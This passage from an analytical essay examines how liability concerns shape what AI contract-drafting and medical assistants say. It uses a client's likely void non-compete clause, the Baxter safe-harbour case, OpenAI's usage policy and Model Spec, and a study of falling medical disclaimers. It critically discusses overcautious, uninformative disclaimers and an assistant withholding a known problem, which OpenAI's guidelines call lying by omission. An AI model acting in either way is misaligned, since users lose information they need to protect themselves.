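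*Asher v. Baxter International* (2004) shows how courts apply the test. Baxter, which makes medical products, had forecast strong growth for 2002. When its results fell short that July, its share price dropped by about a quarter. Investors claimed the company already knew of serious problems when it made the forecasts, including the closure of two low-cost plants and a sterility failure that forced it to destroy several batches of a major product.

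Baxter had published a list of risks specific to its business, and the trial judge thought this was enough. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed that decision and let the case continue. It could not tell whether the list included the risks that mattered most at the time, because the investors had not yet seen Baxter's internal documents. Baxter had also not updated its warnings as the risks changed.

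A company has to name the main risks it faces when it makes a forecast, but the court did not require Baxter to have predicted what actually went wrong. A warning can therefore be adequate even if an unexpected event causes the loss. If the warning is inadequate, investors must still prove that the company knew its forecast was false, because the statute also protects forecasts made without that knowledge.

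The note on clause 7 of the studio's contract would meet the test better than the disclaimer, because it identifies an important reason why the owner might not get what she expects. Even a detailed list of risks would begin to fail if the provider never updated it. A tool that warned about late fees under every contract, but not about non-competes after California's 2024 changes, would have roughly the fault that troubled the court in Baxter's case.

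The comparison works less well when it comes to who knows the facts behind a warning. Baxter knew more about its factories than its investors did, so it was fair to expect Baxter to identify the main risks. With the studio's contract, the owner knows some of the facts needed for a meaningful warning, such as the cost of a day's delay.

The safe harbour also covers only forecasts. "A California court is unlikely to enforce this ban" is partly a prediction, but the assistant's draft also contains claims about current law, and an error in those would be more like a company misstating last year's profits. Investors can also spread their money across many companies and read analysts' reports, while the studio owner has one contract and perhaps nobody to explain it to her.

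The largest difference is what a company gains by being specific. Hope and colleagues found that markets react slightly more to specific risk sections, and Congress separately gave legal protection to companies that write detailed warnings about their forecasts. A provider that identifies a bad clause in a customer's contract has no comparable federal protection. Flagging the clause may reduce the chance of a loss, but in some states it could also help a regulator argue that the provider was practising law.

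## How liability concerns shape what assistants say

A note on clause 7 could save the studio owner money, but the provider takes on some legal risk by writing it. The provider's lawyers may reasonably prefer "This is not legal advice". It is harder to show that this risk explains what assistants actually write.

### The case for saying as little as possible

A provider writes a blanket disclaimer once and shows it to every user at almost no cost. It covers every document the tool produces, including kinds the company did not foresee. It may also help in court, as OpenAI's warnings did in the Walters case. In Texas, a prominent disclaimer keeps legal software outside the definition of practising law.

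The note on clause 7 applies California law to the owner's contract, which is close to what a lawyer does. It also leaves a record that the provider's system had identified the problem. If she keeps the ban and loses money, her lawyer could ask why the assistant wrote the clause at all. Flags also raise expectations, so an owner who loses money over the unflagged clause 11 can complain that a tool able to flag clauses 7 and 9 should have flagged it too.

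LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents for a fee, shows why a drafting service might avoid judging its customers' clauses. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the company's terms of service open by stating that it is not a law firm and that its forms do not replace an attorney. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court found that LegalZoom was not practising law without a licence, because it only helped customers fill in forms from their own answers. Since that reasoning depends on what the service did, a form-filling service that began to judge clauses would have a weaker defence, however prominent its disclaimer.

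The earlier rule for raising a flag counted only the user's gains and losses. With the invented figures for clause 7, the flag was worth $174 to the owner on average and cost her $5 in attention, a net benefit (*B*) of $169. The provider receives only a share of that (*s*), perhaps because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions. If *e* is the expected legal cost of raising the flag and *k* the expected legal cost of staying silent, a provider that considers only its own finances will raise the flag if:

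s × B + k > e

Suppose the flag adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a dispute that costs the provider $100,000, so *e* is $10. If silence carries no legal risk, the provider gains from the flag only if it captures more than about 6% of the owner's $169 benefit. At 3%, it would receive about $5 and stay silent. The provider would avoid an expected cost of $10, but the owner would forgo $169.

A provider can both attach a disclaimer and flag specific risks. The incentive argument therefore explains missing flags better than it explains disclaimers, which take so little effort to add that they are worth having whether or not the tool also flags risks.

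### Why silence can be expensive too

The argument is weaker if *k* is large. A provider whose own tests had revealed a recurring fault could hardly claim ignorance. Under product liability law, failing to warn of a known danger can itself make the provider liable, though that law rarely covers purely financial losses.

If a checker scores every clause for risk but the interface hides the scores from the customer, the provider still has a record of what it knew and didn't disclose. It can avoid creating that record only by not running the check. Liability that depends on knowledge can therefore give providers a reason not to check, which is worse for users than a checker that sometimes makes mistakes.

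A scope statement partly answers the complaint about missed risks. An owner who has read that nobody checked clause 11 would find it hard to claim that she took the lack of a flag as approval.

Law firms buy review tools to flag problems, so *s* is high for these professional customers. The legal risk of serving them is probably lower as well. One lawyer in the workshops run by Cheong and colleagues distinguished tools for the general public from versions sold to attorneys, who remain legally responsible for the advice they give. Another lawyer thought a chatbot could give more detailed advice to sophisticated users, such as corporate clients, because they are less likely to misuse it.

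The LegalBenchmarks.ai study fits this pattern, as it found that specialist legal tools warned about risk more often than general ones. The incentives favour giving the most flags to lawyers, who could have found the problem with clause 7 themselves, and the fewest to the studio owner.

### From the legal department to the screen

Lawyers at an AI company can influence the assistant's replies at several points, some of which the user never sees, though they do not write the replies.

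| Layer | What it does | Can it vary with the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Sets out what customers may use the product for | No |
| Behaviour guidelines | Describe how the company wants its model to respond | Yes |
| Training and evaluation | Teach the model to follow the guidelines and measure whether it does | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions for one product, usually out of the user's sight | Yes |
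| Fixed interface text | Shows every user the same notice | No |

Lawyers have the most control over the first and last rows, where they can approve the exact words and later prove what a customer agreed to or saw. A flag on clause 7 has to come from the middle rows, where the company can make a particular reply more likely but cannot guarantee it.

OpenAI publishes its guidelines in the *Model Spec* (2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly, and calls it partly descriptive and partly a target for training and evaluation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that measure how well the models follow it.

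Even without the threat of lawsuits, evaluation may favour disclaimers because a company that wants to measure caution can count them much more easily than it can check specific risk flags. Simple software can search a thousand replies for "I am not a lawyer", but judging whether a note on clause 7 is correct requires someone who knows California law, and the answer changes with the facts.

System prompts let two products built on the same model behave differently. One company could instruct the model to end every contract with a disclaimer, and another could instruct it to list any clause a court might refuse to enforce. A user who sees only the disclaimer cannot tell whether it came from the model's training or the system prompt.

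### The policy change of October 2025

OpenAI's updated usage policies, effective 29 October 2025, prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government found that ChatGPT still gave legal advice and drafted contracts on request, although some lawyers had celebrated the update as a ban on legal advice. It called the update more a change of wording, and OpenAI said it had not changed how its models behaved. The law firm Baker Donelson took the same view in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, which describes the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability for the output.

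The studio owner may therefore break the policy if she asks ChatGPT for a contract suited to her studio and uses it without a lawyer, even though ChatGPT will write it. The policy does little to protect her from clause 7, but it could give OpenAI an argument if she complained. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended to shift as much responsibility as it could to the user. Legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis said that a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice, which OpenAI's terms make harder to show. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms, though he was unsure whether the wording would be a sufficient defence. He expected the policy to hurt people who represent themselves, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice.

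The 29 October date matters less than news coverage implied, because a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025 already contains the clause about tailored advice. OpenAI may have posted the text before it took effect, or the clause may already have been in force. Either way, Nippon Life's complaint is weak on this point if it treats 29 October as the day OpenAI first addressed the subject.

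The tone of OpenAI's policy also changed. OpenAI used to tell users they should have "flexibility" to use the services as they saw fit, but in the newer version it aims to set "a reasonable bar for acceptable use". FindLaw reads the revision as a response to OpenAI's need for stronger legal protection.

OpenAI's behaviour guidelines, the Model Spec, support its claim that the model stayed the same. OpenAI published a new version on 27 October, two days before the policy took effect. The summary of that version in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers mental health, users' real-world relationships, the handling of instructions from software tools and minor edits, but does not mention legal advice.

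### What the guidelines ask the model to do

In that October 2025 version, OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, along with helping users and preventing serious harm. It accepts that these goals can conflict. Several of the instructions bear on clause 7, and OpenAI ranks them by authority. Companies that build products on the model can override a developer-level instruction, but ordinary users cannot. Users can override a user-level instruction if they do so explicitly, and context alone can override a guideline.

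| Instruction | Level | What it would mean for clause 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Give information on legal matters without definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer or suggest licensed help where appropriate | Developer | A disclaimer, and caution about telling the owner what to do |
| Do not mislead, including by withholding important information | User | Tell her that the ban is probably void |
| Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does | Guideline | "Very likely", and "if California law governs" |
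| Point out when a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals | Guideline | Explain briefly that the ban may not protect her, then respect her decision |

Suppose the owner types, "Just the contract, please, no commentary." On a strict reading, the disclaimer stays, because she cannot override the instruction behind it. Her request could more easily remove the flag, since two of the instructions that support it are only guidelines. The rule against misleading her is stronger. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as "lying by omission", and an assistant that recognised the ban as void and wrote it without comment would come close to that. The rule does not apply if the assistant never noticed the problem.

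OpenAI illustrates its instructions with sample replies, two of which are close to a drafting tool's work. In one, a user who earlier said that saving for a home is a priority asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. OpenAI wants the assistant to raise the conflict between quitting and saving before drafting, and marks a reply that just supplies the letter as a violation.

In the other case, a user asks the model to add labels to a short piece of code that contains a bug. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels, leave the bug in place and warn the user about it, as the sample note does with the non-compete. But if a developer has asked for only the code, the model should return it without a warning. A drafting product that passes only the contract text from the model to a word processor could lose its flags in the same way, for reasons unrelated to liability.

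The guidelines also discourage caution for its own sake. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. When a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, a reply that does little more than explain that the assistant is not a licensed adviser violates the guidelines. The preferred reply includes a caution but also offers general information about investing and helps the user think through the decision.

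In OpenAI's medical example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. Answering "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation, but the assistant may explain that this condition is the typical cause of such dizziness, suggest standing up slowly and list the symptoms that call for a doctor. By analogy, the sample note's "very likely void" and its condition about California law are probably permitted too, though OpenAI gives no contract example to confirm this.

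OpenAI records a later update to the document in December 2025, mainly about teenagers, and another on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### The lawyers' stricter line

The legal experts consulted by Cheong and colleagues suggested stricter limits than OpenAI's medical example does. They suggested that, to give information rather than advice, a chatbot should not make definitive judgments about the legal consequences of a user's case, recommend actions, predict outcomes or weigh drawbacks against benefits. The sample note on clause 7 would break at least two of these limits, because it predicts how a court would treat the ban and suggests deleting it.

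A version that followed their advice might read:

> Clause 7 is a non-compete. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from practicing a lawful profession. Which state's law will govern this contract? A lawyer can tell you how the section applies to a freelancer.

In the cautious version, the assistant still warns about one clause and asks for a fact it needs. But the owner now has to work out for herself that she could not rely on the ban, and the assistant doesn't suggest a narrower clause. If Frantz's results with explicit instructions carry over to contracts, this version leaves out the parts most likely to change what she does.

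Even this version would have worried some participants. One argued that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them already takes legal judgment: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer." Another thought that uncontrolled legal advice from a chatbot amounts to the unauthorized practice of law, because chatbot providers avoid the professional duties that bind attorneys. On that view, a disclaimer adds to the problem by helping providers avoid those duties.

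Other participants were more willing to let a chatbot give tailored answers, and they tended to use AI more often. The correlation was statistically significant, but a sample of 20 people is weak evidence. If it holds more widely, lawyers' advice on flags may become more permissive as they use the tools more.

One caveat the experts wanted was that conversations with a chatbot are not privileged, which the Heppner ruling later confirmed. This caveat is more useful than "this is not legal advice". A provider could show it when a user starts to describe a dispute and leave it out when she only wants a template.

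### The fall in medical disclaimers

If fear of liability largely determines what assistants write, disclaimers should be common wherever a wrong answer could hurt somebody, as in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions were based on what patients search for online and covered symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. The researchers counted replies containing a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

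| Year of the models | Number of models | Average share of replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The researchers estimate a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year. That trend fits the four averages in the table, the first of which comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the figures compare older and newer models on the same questions and do not show what users saw in 2022.

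The decline was also less even than the averages suggest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies. If all nine models from that year count equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%. Most developers had apparently dropped the wording by 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Flash kept that year's average up.

The results for pictures are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin pictures. A simple average of the four 2025 models' rates is about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one than reported.

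Liability concerns don't explain some of the evidence well. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions. A company worried mainly about being sued would be unlikely to leave disclaimers out of nearly all its answers about drug interactions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated their liability for errors about drugs and diagnoses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also all American companies facing similar laws, so the law alone cannot explain why one Gemini model used disclaimers so much more than its rivals did at the time, although the companies' lawyers may have judged the risk differently.

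### Other explanations for the fall

Part of the decline may be a change of wording. Sharma and colleagues did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", because it does not describe the model's own limits. Under OpenAI's October 2025 guidelines, an assistant can say either that it is not a professional or that the user should seek licensed help. A model could follow those guidelines by recommending licensed help in every medical answer and still score zero in this study.

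Companies may also have moved the disclaimer out of the replies and into the app around them. Sharma and colleagues sent their questions through the developer API, so they did not see the notices that consumer apps display. ChatGPT has a general notice asking users to check important facts, which OpenAI describes as independent of the model's replies. Once that notice covers every conversation and the terms of use cover every customer, repeating the message in each reply adds little legal protection. A company could therefore include fewer disclaimers in replies and still care about liability as much as before.

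Improved accuracy is another possible explanation for the loss of disclaimers. Across the medical images, models that made more accurate diagnoses used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers might have decided that more reliable answers needed less of a warning, but newer training could also have caused both the higher accuracy and the loss of disclaimers. The models added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer, than to low-risk ones, so the disclaimers did give a little information about the case.

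The clearest public reason for removing caveats is that users dislike them. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update that it said reflected user feedback and would reduce unnecessary "caveats" and other interruptions. The update came almost a year after the medical tests, so it cannot have caused the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured, but it shows that a developer will remove cautious wording to make its product more pleasant. Similar pressure may well have existed earlier, since users can easily switch to a competitor that interrupts them less.

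Early caveats may not have come mainly from lawyers. The first models made many mistakes, and a company could sincerely want to warn people about them. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many articles that end by recommending a doctor or a lawyer.

Legal answers may not have changed in the same way as medical ones. The chatbots in the Open University's 2024 study all gave disclaimers, but a single set of models cannot show a trend. Researchers could repeat the medical test with a few hundred legal questions and models from different years. They would need separate counts of statements such as "I am not a lawyer", referrals to a lawyer, and warnings about a specific problem. If generic disclaimers became rarer while specific warnings became more common, users would have lost very little, but if both became rarer, assistants would have become less cautious.

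### What companies have disclosed about their motives

OpenAI's guidelines list protection from legal harm as a goal, and the company relies on its terms and warnings when people sue it. Liability is therefore a plausible reason for disclaimers in general, but OpenAI does not explain how much that goal influenced its specific instruction on legal and medical advice. The instruction can equally be read as protecting users, who should not rely on a chatbot alone for such decisions.

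Most statements about the motive for OpenAI's October 2025 policy change come from outside lawyers. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Government asked about the intent behind the new terms. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health AI team, wrote on X that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. That statement does not explain why the wording changed.

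There is even less evidence about flags that never appeared. If a drafting tool does not flag a problem in clause 7, its provider may have removed the warning on its lawyers' advice, judged that users would find it annoying, or failed to detect the problem. The studio owner cannot tell which happened. The provider's records could show which, for example if they include a test of a version with flags and the reason it was not released. Advice from the provider's lawyers would probably be the best evidence of a liability motive, but attorney-client privilege usually keeps it confidential, even in a lawsuit.
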